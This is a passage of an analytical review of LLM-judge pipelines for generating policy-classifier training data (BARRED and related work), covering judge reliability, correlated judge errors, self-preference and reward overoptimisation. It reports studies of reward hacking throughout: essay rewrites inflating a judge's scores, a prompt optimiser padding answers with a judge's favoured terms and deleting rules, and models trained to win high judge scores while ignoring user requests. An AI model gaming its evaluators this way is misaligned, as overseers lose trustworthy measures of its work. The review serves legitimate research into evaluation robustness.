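Mazza and Levi's fourth printed rewrite shows how such a loss happens. The policy tells a customer-service agent to send a set redirect message once a user has repeated or rephrased the same message three times. The generator had to write a compliant chat in which the user swaps in words of opposite meaning. Under its instructions, a small change like this matters and should not count as a repeat.

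The draft is about parlays, bets that combine several outcomes, called legs. The user asks whether adding legs raises the potential payout, then whether adding them lowers it, then whether removing them lowers it. The agent answers each question normally and never sends the redirect message. Whether the agent complied depends on whether these are three questions or one question asked three ways.

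In the first round, one judge called the chat compliant and the other called it a violation. Both reversed their verdicts in the second round, so they still disagreed. The objection sent back to the generator was that the user was "iterating on the same idea".

This objection is reasonable, because the first and third questions have the same answer for the same reason, and the policy covers rephrasing. But the opposite view is also reasonable, and it was the one in the generator's instructions. The threshold is unclear too. The paper explains the compliant label as meaning three or fewer repetitions, which would make the draft compliant on either reading, but the rule itself seems to apply from the third message.

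In the accepted version, the user asks whether adding legs raises the payout and whether removing them lowers it. The user no longer asks whether adding legs lowers the payout, and instead thanks the agent and asks about cashing out a bet before all the games finish.

The label is now correct whether or not reversed questions count as repeats, because counting them gives only two repeats and the rule requires three. But a classifier can therefore no longer learn from this example how to treat reversed questions, since it gets the chat right either way.

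Mazza and Levi present the example as a case of feedback guiding effective refinement, and they are right about the label. But the debate checks only the label. The revision prompt instructs the generator to produce a challenging boundary case and to follow the assigned dimension as well as it can, but as the paper describes the procedure, no later step checks whether it did.

The acceptance rule therefore works against the generator's instructions. BARRED asks for cases near the policy boundary, then accepts only those on which two judges agree. When the judges disagree, removing the disputed part is an easy way to get agreement. In two of the four printed rewrites, the disputed material disappeared and the label stayed the same, but the four are illustrations and can't show how often this happens.

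Other pipelines do check for it. The verifier in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) checks separately whether each synthetic example is correct for the task and whether it faithfully makes the change the generator was asked to make. An example enters the training set only if it passes both checks. For the parlay chat, a similar check would have to determine whether the label still depends on the reversed questions. Another model would be making that judgement, but the question is narrower than whether the chat violates the policy.

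BARRED's results don't show how much of its benefit comes from revision, because Mazza and Levi didn't test a version that uses the debate only as a filter, discarding examples that fail instead of revising them. In an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes, they trained classifiers on data made in three ways. Accuracy on human-labelled test examples was 85 percent with the full debate loop, 58 percent with unchecked first drafts, and 53 percent with self-refinement, in which a single model criticises and rewrites its own text. The full loop is clearly much better than no checking. The gap between 58 and 53 could be chance, since the human-labelled test sets have at most 200 examples, but rewriting without an independent judge evidently didn't help.

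### Essays rewritten for a judge

In an early experiment on revision, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's scores with people's. The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by humans. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. A second copy, the author, revised the essay in response. There were two separate runs of five rounds each, one with GPT-3.5 in both roles and one with GPT-4.

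The researchers also hired 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds, who used the judge's rubric. Three of them graded each essay, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. For further comparison, a fresh copy of the judge scored the essays without seeing the earlier exchanges or influencing the rewrites.

With GPT-3.5, the original essays got similar scores from the judge in the loop and the humans, but the judge rated the rewrites much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The fresh judge used the same model and rubric, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation can't have come only from the model's general scoring bias.

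Pan and colleagues then varied whether each side could see one or three earlier rounds. When author and judge saw the same number, the judge's scores drifted away from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When one side saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues think a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. The evidence for this is fairly thin, with 23 essays in each setting.

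The drift also depended on what the judge was scoring. Human scores kept rising along with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores rose for one round at most, and in some cases later fell. BARRED's GPS rule is closer to grammar, because a reader can check it against something definite, while the ban on health advice is closer to style.

GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its judge still gave higher scores than the humans, but the human scores also rose in later rounds. Both models are now old, and the drop between them is some reason to expect less inflation from current models.

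BARRED avoids the arrangement that did worst in this experiment, because its judges start each debate with only the current text and the criterion, much like the fresh judge. But Pan and colleagues' fresh judge only scored essays written for another copy of it, while BARRED's generator responds to the objections of its own fresh judges. The fresh judge's good record with the essays may therefore not carry over to BARRED.

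### A judge's favourite vocabulary

The more recent *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running commercial systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt to raise that model's score. Most of the work was contract review. In some tests, the reviewing model had to identify a problem clause and explain it, and a judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's.

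The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimising model changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those terms. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in finding actual defects did not change.

The optimiser found the judge's preference without being told about it, because using the right words was easier than finding more defects. Wahi concludes more generally that "an optimizer converges to the decision boundary of whatever grades it". If that also holds for a generator revising training examples, the accepted set would drift toward the judge's decision boundary.

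This is only one incident. Wahi's test suites have between 9 and 100 cases, mostly under 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The suites that scored explanations this way have at most 19 cases. At that size, 23.1 percent can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0 percent requires the number of cases to be a multiple of five, so the two rates cover different sets of cases unless the figures pool several suites. All the models came from one family, and the systems are not public.

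The optimiser was also revising a prompt, not training examples. A prompt change that satisfies the judge once affects every later answer, whereas BARRED's generator has to satisfy its judges again for each example. However, an explanation that uses the right vocabulary but adds no insight resembles a convincing but wrong training example.

In another incident from the same report, a data-processing bug had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The reviewing model correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the faulty label and counted this as an error, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The fault lay in the reference label rather than the judge's own reading, but the optimiser had no way to detect that the verdict was wrong. A generator that receives a mistaken objection has no way to detect the mistake either.

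### Convincing errors and real improvements

Mathematics problems make it easier to separate convincing answers from correct ones, because each problem has a known solution. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy had stayed at about 20 percent.

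The wrong answers that the judge now accepted were shorter on average than before and looked well structured, but their arithmetic was wrong, so the new errors weren't superficial tricks. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the true solution and kept everything else the same, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about 3 points. So the inflation came from using the judge's approval as the target, not from the training method.

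Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it started at 84 percent accuracy, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 points. There is a simple reason for this. The judge can't pass more than 100 percent of answers, so

pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

A generator that usually gets the label right can make few convincing errors. It can make more on BARRED's boundary cases, because it will be wrong more often there.

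Zhou's method changes the model's weights, which is stronger pressure than a few rounds of revision. It is also less direct, since the model learns only which answers passed and receives no objections. Trained models can also find new tricks when developers block one. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a small judge learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers added a reward term based on length, other tricks appeared.

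Revision guided by a judge can also produce real gains. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested a single round of it on medical questions. The judge read the question, the answer and a grading rubric, and chose up to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight. It then wrote its feedback in a separate step without the rubric, so it couldn't pass on the rubric's wording. The answering model revised its answer, and a different model graded the result. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

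Revision led to larger improvements with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge than with GPT-OSS-20B in every matched comparison. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, so favouritism within a model family is unlikely to explain the difference. These results favour revision, but they cover only one round, with a rubric to guide the judge. In Pan and colleagues' essays, too, any improvement the human graders saw tended to come in the first round.

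A judge's rejection can also end the rewriting. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared a model that keeps rewriting its own answers with one that stops when a judge finds that quality has dropped. Without the judge, the fifth version was sometimes worse than the second. With the judge, the final answers won up to 72.5 percent of comparisons against those from rewriting alone. In BARRED, a rejection leads to another rewrite, so the judge's mistakes can keep changing the text.

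### How hard a system can push on a flawed score

Researchers have studied the general problem most closely for reward models, which are trained to score responses as people would. The standard reference is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it.

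A language model then wrote n responses to each prompt, and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest. This is best-of-n sampling. The gold score of the chosen response followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen responses as a group differ from the language model's ordinary output. α describes how much true quality rises at first, and β how quickly the small model's errors cancel the gain. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, although the small model's score keeps improving. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. Because d grows slowly with n, this extends the range of d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

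Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's score were the true quality plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed, choosing higher scores would always raise true quality on average, though by less than the gain in score. The decline must therefore involve some other kind of error. For a policy judge, this suggests that random mistakes mostly waste effort, while a quirk of the judge can make further optimisation harmful.

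Later work has extended and qualified the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a closely related formula, which Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning, also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the problem both in training and in selection among finished outputs.

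But true quality doesn't always fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under some mathematical assumptions, true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on how the errors in the score relate to true quality, so knowing that a judge is imperfect isn't enough to predict a decline.

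The newest of these laws adds the amount of data behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of preferences and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, supporting twice as much optimisation takes the square of the data, for example a million comparisons instead of a thousand.

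These formulas don't transfer directly to a refine-until-accepted loop. A judge that works from a one-sentence policy has no M to put into the equation. The loop also stops at the first text that passes instead of searching for the highest score, so with blind redrafting, extra tries don't optimize harder against the judge for a given prompt.

Revision restores the pressure, and the number of rounds is the closest equivalent to n in best-of-n sampling. KL would be a poor way to compare the two. Gao and colleagues warn against using it across different methods because a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour, and an objection from the judge is meant to prompt that kind of change.

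Wahi worries about this in a system designed to prevent it. When a second model rejects a proposed prompt change, the optimiser revises it with access to all the earlier objections. A change that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better at satisfying the model that grades it. Wahi allows only three attempts, partly for that reason. BARRED's revision prompt includes only the latest failed text and the arguments against it, so the generator gets less of the judges' history, but the earlier objections have already shaped that text.

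## How reliable judges are on text selected to satisfy them

Language-model judges usually agree well with people on ordinary test sets. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that the scores of 36 correlated with human scores at 0.80 or higher. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing financial language models, two judges each agreed with a human on about nine answers in ten.

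The 90 percent figure is an average over one mix of texts, and a refine-until-accepted loop produces a different mix. The loop prompts for hard cases, keeps only those the judge passes, and rewrites the others to meet the judge's objections. We therefore can't assume that about 90 percent of the labels such a judge accepts are right.

The average also doesn't show which way each judge errs. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. In a training-data loop, Claude's leniency would let more wrong labels through, and DeepSeek's strictness would send more sound examples back for rewriting.

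### Overall agreement and close comparisons

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response it scored highest gave 21 percent of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

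Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. The judge could identify which prompts had generally better responses, but that doesn't help with choosing among four responses to the same prompt. It also gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. Part of the weakness came from the scoring format. When Landesberg had the judge compare two responses directly, it captured 61 percent of the possible improvement, against 21 percent when it scored the same pairs separately.

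In a refine-until-accepted loop, the judge also has to tell whether a rewrite deserves a label that a very similar draft did not. A judge can reach 90 percent agreement on a test set by getting the obvious cases right, but BARRED instructs its generator to avoid such cases.

Small changes in wording can also make a judge less reliable, and a generator that rewrites rejected drafts makes small changes all the time. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that a safety judge's miss rate on harmful texts rose by up to 24 percentage points after changes that left the texts just as harmful.

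### What people found among one judge's accepted texts

The most direct evidence comes from safety testing, in which researchers try to make chatbots produce harmful text and use a judge to count the successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such successes by hand. It used five attack methods on four open models, with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the outputs from 0 to 1, and people rated only those that scored above 0.5. Their scale ran from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

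Of these 6,642 outputs, people rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. The paper reports 78 percent as harmful and 22 percent as harmless, but the counts imply the reverse. The distribution of ratings also fits the counts, since 1 was the most common rating and 5 the least common. If these outputs were training examples with the target label "violating", about 78 percent would be false acceptances.

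Even an accurate judge can produce a figure like that. Most attacks fail, and one of the methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the problem is the same as with drafts whose labels are rarely correct. If 1 percent of outputs are harmful, a judge that correctly classifies 97 percent of harmful outputs and 97 percent of harmless ones is still wrong about three quarters of the outputs it flags.

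False acceptances can also change which attack looks best. In one comparison, the method with the most attempts had the highest success rate by the judge's count, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false acceptances.

They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the outputs, half of them harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45 percent of one group of outputs and 58 percent of another. A different cut-off would not have helped much. For another judge, JailJudge, the chance that a random harmful output got a higher score than a random harmless one ranged from 48 to 64 percent, depending on the attack.

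The HarmBench classifier does far better on ordinary test data. Yang Gao (2026) found in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that the classifier caught 97 percent of the harmful texts in its validation set, and that 84 percent of the texts it flagged were harmful.

Both results can be true, because StrongREJECT had already classified every output in the first test as harmful. If the other judges rely on similar cues, those cues can't separate the harmful outputs from the harmless ones in this sample. The sample also leaves out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. It therefore measures StrongREJECT's false acceptances, but not how much harmful text it missed or any judge's overall accuracy. The paper's conclusion that judges do little better than chance in adversarial testing is too broad, but it may well hold for text that another judge has already accepted.

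Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The human raters counted a response as harmful if it showed willingness to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge with a different definition could read the text correctly and still disagree with them.

The researchers also looked at whether outputs became more harmful as an attack progressed. Human ratings stayed roughly flat, and the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, unlike in Pan and colleagues' essays, where the judge's scores diverged from the human ones. The result is hard to interpret because people rated only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the ratings were already fairly high at the start, as the researchers point out.

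### Training a model against a judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on a judge's scores for a long time. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton in their work on reward models, they used a large model in place of human judgement. This model, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges, which had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, wrote out their reasoning first.

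Three small language models were then trained with reinforcement learning, for up to 1,200 steps, to get higher scores from one of the judges. When the judge didn't reason, most of them eventually got the top score from that judge, while the large model's scores for them rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The large model gave higher and higher scores to the models trained against the reasoning judges. When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to get high scores with responses that failed to do what the user asked. The large model kept giving such responses high scores even after the researchers changed its instructions to target this behaviour.

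A judge from outside the experiment also gave high scores. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the Llama model scored 89.6 percent, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts. The two models that started from Qwen did not reach this level.

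The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set did not predict any of this:

| Judge | Agreement (100 = perfect) | Large model's scores for models trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a scoring guide for each prompt | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, but not learned from the large model | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the large model | 85.9 | Kept rising |
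| 8B, reasoning learned from the large model | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Scores that "kept rising" don't necessarily mean that the responses improved, since the final scores came from a model, not people. As in Zhou's experiment, the training also applied much more pressure than a few revision rounds would. But the results show that a second judge's approval can be weak evidence that the first judge was right.

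### Random errors and shared errors

A common response to an unreliable judge is to have several judges vote. Voting reduces random errors, because different judges make them on different texts, but it doesn't help with a judge quirk that the whole panel shares.

Suppose each judge is wrong on 10 percent of texts. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same text:

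3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

Now suppose that every judge misreads the same 5 percent of texts, perhaps symptom lists, and that its other errors are random. Each judge is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but the vote will always be wrong on the shared 5 percent.

| Judges voting | All errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
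| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

BARRED requires its two judges to agree, which is stricter than a majority vote. Both judges would accept a wrong label 1 percent of the time if their errors were independent, and 5.3 percent of the time if they shared half of their errors. In the second case, almost all of the wrong labels they accepted would be on the kind of text that both judges misread.

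Real panels share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel is roughly

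k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if their errors were independent. In about half of the 51 cases, the judges wrongly saw a contradiction, although only 16.5 percent of the 1,000 items were contradictions. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent.

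More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better response. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with one another.

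BARRED uses one model with two different prompts. Hossain and colleagues also tried two prompting formats on each of five small open models. On one dataset, a model's errors under the two formats overlapped less than the errors of different models did, and on another they overlapped more.

Judges may make the same errors because the written rule is incomplete. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. One possible explanation in the paper is that the human raters followed conventions that the scoring rules never stated. For example, if the people who wrote a ban on health advice all think it allows symptom lists but never wrote that down, every judge that reads the rule literally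 could make the same mistake.

Agreement among judges can also reflect habits that people don't share. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three recent models and three people rated legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did, but none had a correlation above 0.33 with the average human ranking. Most of the human ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes agreement look lower than it is.

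### When the same model writes and judges

BARRED and GRAID each use a single model as both generator and judge. A model that misapplies a rule when generating text is likely to misapply it when judging. Pan and colleagues traced part of the inflation in their essay scores to history shared by the generator and judge, but judges can also rate their own text more highly without shared history.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this in a setting close to policy judging. Each judge decided whether a text met a single written criterion, yes or no, and for two of the datasets a program could check the answer. For each judge they calculated

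(share of its own failing texts that it wrongly passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failing texts that it wrongly passes)

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On criteria for code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-5's ratio was so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, right on 97 percent of the code criteria. On simple instructions such as "no commas", nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. A panel of five models from different families reduced the favouritism without removing it.

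When the same model writes and judges the drafts, any draft that doesn't deserve its target label is the judge's own work. If the judge is more lenient towards its own failing texts than towards others', its false-acceptance rate on other people's test sets will understate how often it accepts bad drafts in the loop.

Much self-preference is justified, however. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models choose between their own answer and another model's when exactly one was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose that answer 86 percent of the time. Such cases were rare for a strong model, but they cause the false acceptances.

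Using a different model as the judge may not be enough if it is related to the model that wrote the text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on text from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had judges compare the students' answers. They call it preference leakage when a judge favours a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. They measure it by how far a judge's win rate for its related student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student.

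| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One trained on the other's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect wasn't universal, as the score was close to zero when the two judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The judges could not reliably recognise their related students' answers when asked to, but a small classifier could tell the three groups of students apart 82 percent of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or format cut the score by about half for GPT and Gemini.

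In a refine-until-accepted loop, the judge may favour a related generator's examples for their style, so a judge from the same family as the generator is only partly independent of it. This risk arises when the judge screens training examples. The policy classifier trained on them outputs only a label, so it has no writing style for a judge to favour.

### Stronger judges

Chen and colleagues found that models that solved problems better also tended to judge other models' solutions better, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. Judges also chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and the reduction was largest for models trained to reason at length. Pombal and colleagues, however, found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on simple instructions.

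*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. But making fewer errors usually matters more than making independent ones. On RewardBench, a majority vote of Hossain and colleagues' three leading models was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for five small open models whose errors were much less correlated.

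Most of that advantage disappeared on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The three leading models averaged 71 percent accuracy and the small ones 65 percent. The leading models' majority vote was 68 percent accurate, slightly worse than their average. Some of these errors may actually be contested or mistaken human labels. But policy boundaries are contested too, so a judge's high score on general tests is a poor guide to how it will handle the cases BARRED requires.

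## What classifiers learn from accepted data

A judge's errors can affect the policy classifier only through the accepted set. Examples the judge wrongly rejected are missing from the set, and those it wrongly accepted have the wrong label. These two kinds of error shift the learned boundary in different ways, which is easiest to see when each text is reduced to a single number.

### A policy with one dimension

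Suppose each text has a score between −1 and 1. The policy forbids scores above 0, but the judge flags only those above 0.3. The generator writes drafts across the whole range, all with correct labels.

The judge accepts every compliant draft and every violating draft above 0.3. It rejects violating drafts between 0 and 0.3 because it misclassifies them as compliant. If the developer discards them, all the remaining labels are correct, but the training data has no examples between 0 and 0.3.

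Any line inside that gap separates the accepted examples perfectly. A maximum-margin classifier picks the line farthest from the nearest examples on both sides, which is at 0.15. It therefore allows texts between 0 and 0.15, which the policy forbids. This reproduces half of the judge's error, even though every training label is correct. Real classifiers lean towards the same kind of line. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that the usual training method favours maximum-margin solutions.

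Revising rejected drafts moves the line only if it puts texts labelled "compliant" in the gap, which requires some drafts to start with a wrong label. Suppose a draft labelled "compliant" scores 0.5. The judge rejects it, the generator tones it down to 0.25, and the judge accepts it. With enough such rewrites, the "compliant" examples reach up to 0.3, and so does the line. Revising a violating draft that scores 0.2 doesn't move the line, because the generator makes it more blatant until it scores above 0.3, where there were already examples.

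| Accepted data | Learned boundary | Share of the judge's error inherited |
|---|---|---|
| All drafts, no judge | 0 | None |
| Filtered drafts | 0.15 | Half |
| Filtered drafts plus "compliant" rewrites up to 0.3 | 0.3 | All |

So missing cases leave the boundary uncertain, while false acceptances move it to the judge's boundary. A few can be enough to do this, because the judge has rejected every correctly labelled example in the gap, so nothing in the data contradicts them. A single false acceptance at 0.25 would move a maximum-margin line to 0.275, although a fine-tuned language model would probably shift less in response to one example.

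BARRED requires both judges to agree, which changes the result. Suppose one judge labels texts above −0.2 as violations and the other only those above 0.3. The accepted set then has compliant examples below −0.2 and violating ones above 0.3, and the classifier's boundary falls at 0.05, closer to the policy's boundary than either judge's is. Rewriting can't put mislabelled texts in the gap, because one judge always rejects them. But if both judges are too lenient, with boundaries at 0.2 and 0.3, rewrites labelled "compliant" can reach 0.2, and the classifier's boundary moves to 0.25.

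Real texts differ in many ways, and pretraining already gives a classifier some information about what "health advice" means, so gaps near the boundary may do less harm than they do here. *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026) tested a filter that kept only generated texts close to real examples of their class and dropped many that fell between classes. With ten real examples per class, the filtered texts raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to 72.1. SMOTE, an older method that interpolates between real examples to create artificial ones, reached 67.2. The advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew. However, an average over ordinary test data is a poor measure of performance on the contested cases that such a filter removes.

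### BARRED's classifiers compared with their judge

Mazza and Levi tested their classifiers on human-labeled and synthetic examples. They made the synthetic tests much like the training data, with new seeds and dimensions, and a person checked every example. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, before and after training on BARRED's data, and for GPT-5-mini, which generated and judged that data.

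| Task | Nano untrained, human labels | Nano trained, human labels | GPT-5-mini, human labels | Nano untrained, synthetic | Nano trained, synthetic | GPT-5-mini, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 52% | 96% | 94% | 60% | 93% | 90% |
| GPS coordinates | 70% | 87% | 87% | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| Plan checking | 52% | 93% | 92% | 53% | 98% | 93% |
| Health advice | 80% | 89% | 73% | 91% | 99% | 94% |

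The health-advice result is the paper's strongest evidence that a classifier doesn't simply copy its judge. On the 200 human-labeled test examples, the judge, GPT-5-mini, got about 54 wrong and the trained classifier got about 22 wrong. The classifier therefore matched the human label on at least about 32 of the examples that GPT-5-mini got wrong.

This test is also the most independent of the four, because its examples come from an existing benchmark of more than 5,000 labelled texts. For the GPS rule, only 22 of the 112 test cases come from an existing benchmark, and Mazza and Levi added the rest. For plan checking, an annotator created all the invalid plans by inserting faults into valid ones.

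On the other three tasks, the classifier could have copied its judge's errors. For the GPS rule, the classifier and GPT-5-mini each made about 15 errors, which could be the same ones or entirely different. Even on health advice, all 22 of the classifier's errors could come from its judge. Comparing the two models' answers text by text would settle this, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

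A classifier could do better than its judge here for several reasons. GPT-4.1-nano was already more accurate than GPT-5-mini on health advice before training (80 percent versus 73), so it may have retained a more accurate concept of health advice. GPT-5-mini's 73 percent also comes from a single classification prompt, whereas BARRED uses two differently prompted judges and a debate. If the judges tend to err in opposite directions, requiring agreement could cancel some of their errors, as in the one-dimensional example. BARRED also draws the two labels with equal probability. If GPT-5-mini labels too many texts as advice, an accepted set with roughly equal numbers of each label could correct for that.

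The trained classifier scored 99 percent on synthetic health examples, possibly because the synthetic test is easier than the human one. All seven untrained models in the comparison also scored higher on the synthetic health test, by 6 to 21 points, so the classifier's score is not clear evidence that it has learned the style of generated text. If the synthetic test's examples passed through a debate, as the training data did, the most contested cases are missing from it too.

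The improvement from training is more informative than the gap itself, but the result depends on how improvement is measured. On health advice, GPT-4.1-nano gained 9 points on the human test and 8 on the synthetic one, which suggests that it didn't adapt to synthetic text in particular. But those gains removed almost half of its errors on the human test and almost nine tenths on the synthetic test, so by this measure training helped more on synthetic text. Neither measure can separate learning the policy from learning the generator's style.

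### What the ablation measured

The ablation described earlier also included a synthetic test. Classifiers trained with BARRED's full loop scored 99 percent on that test and 85 percent on human labels. Those trained on unchecked first drafts scored 65 and 58 percent, and those trained with self-refinement scored 65 and 53 percent.

Mazza and Levi don't name the task or the classifier behind the figures of 85 and 99 percent, and no classifier in their main results has both. The nearest match is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on health advice, with 85 and 98 percent. The figures could also come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained but left out of the main table. They are unlikely to be averages over the four tasks, since none of the three classifiers in the table averages close to both.

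If the classifier was the larger Qwen model on health advice, it scored 60 percent on the human test before any training. In that case, training on unchecked drafts would not have improved it, and training on self-refined drafts would have made it worse.

That result is surprisingly bad if the drafts' wrong labels were random. Random errors that affect both labels equally, and fewer than half of the examples, make the boundary harder to learn but don't move it. One possible explanation is that the generator overshoots in both directions when asked for texts close to the boundary. Many labels there would then be reversed, and the examples meant to be most informative would mislead the classifier.

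The ablation shows that checking with a debate helped a great deal in this setting, whatever the cause. This is evidence against the third claim, that the result is worse than the alternatives, but only for the two alternatives tested.

### GRAID's gains

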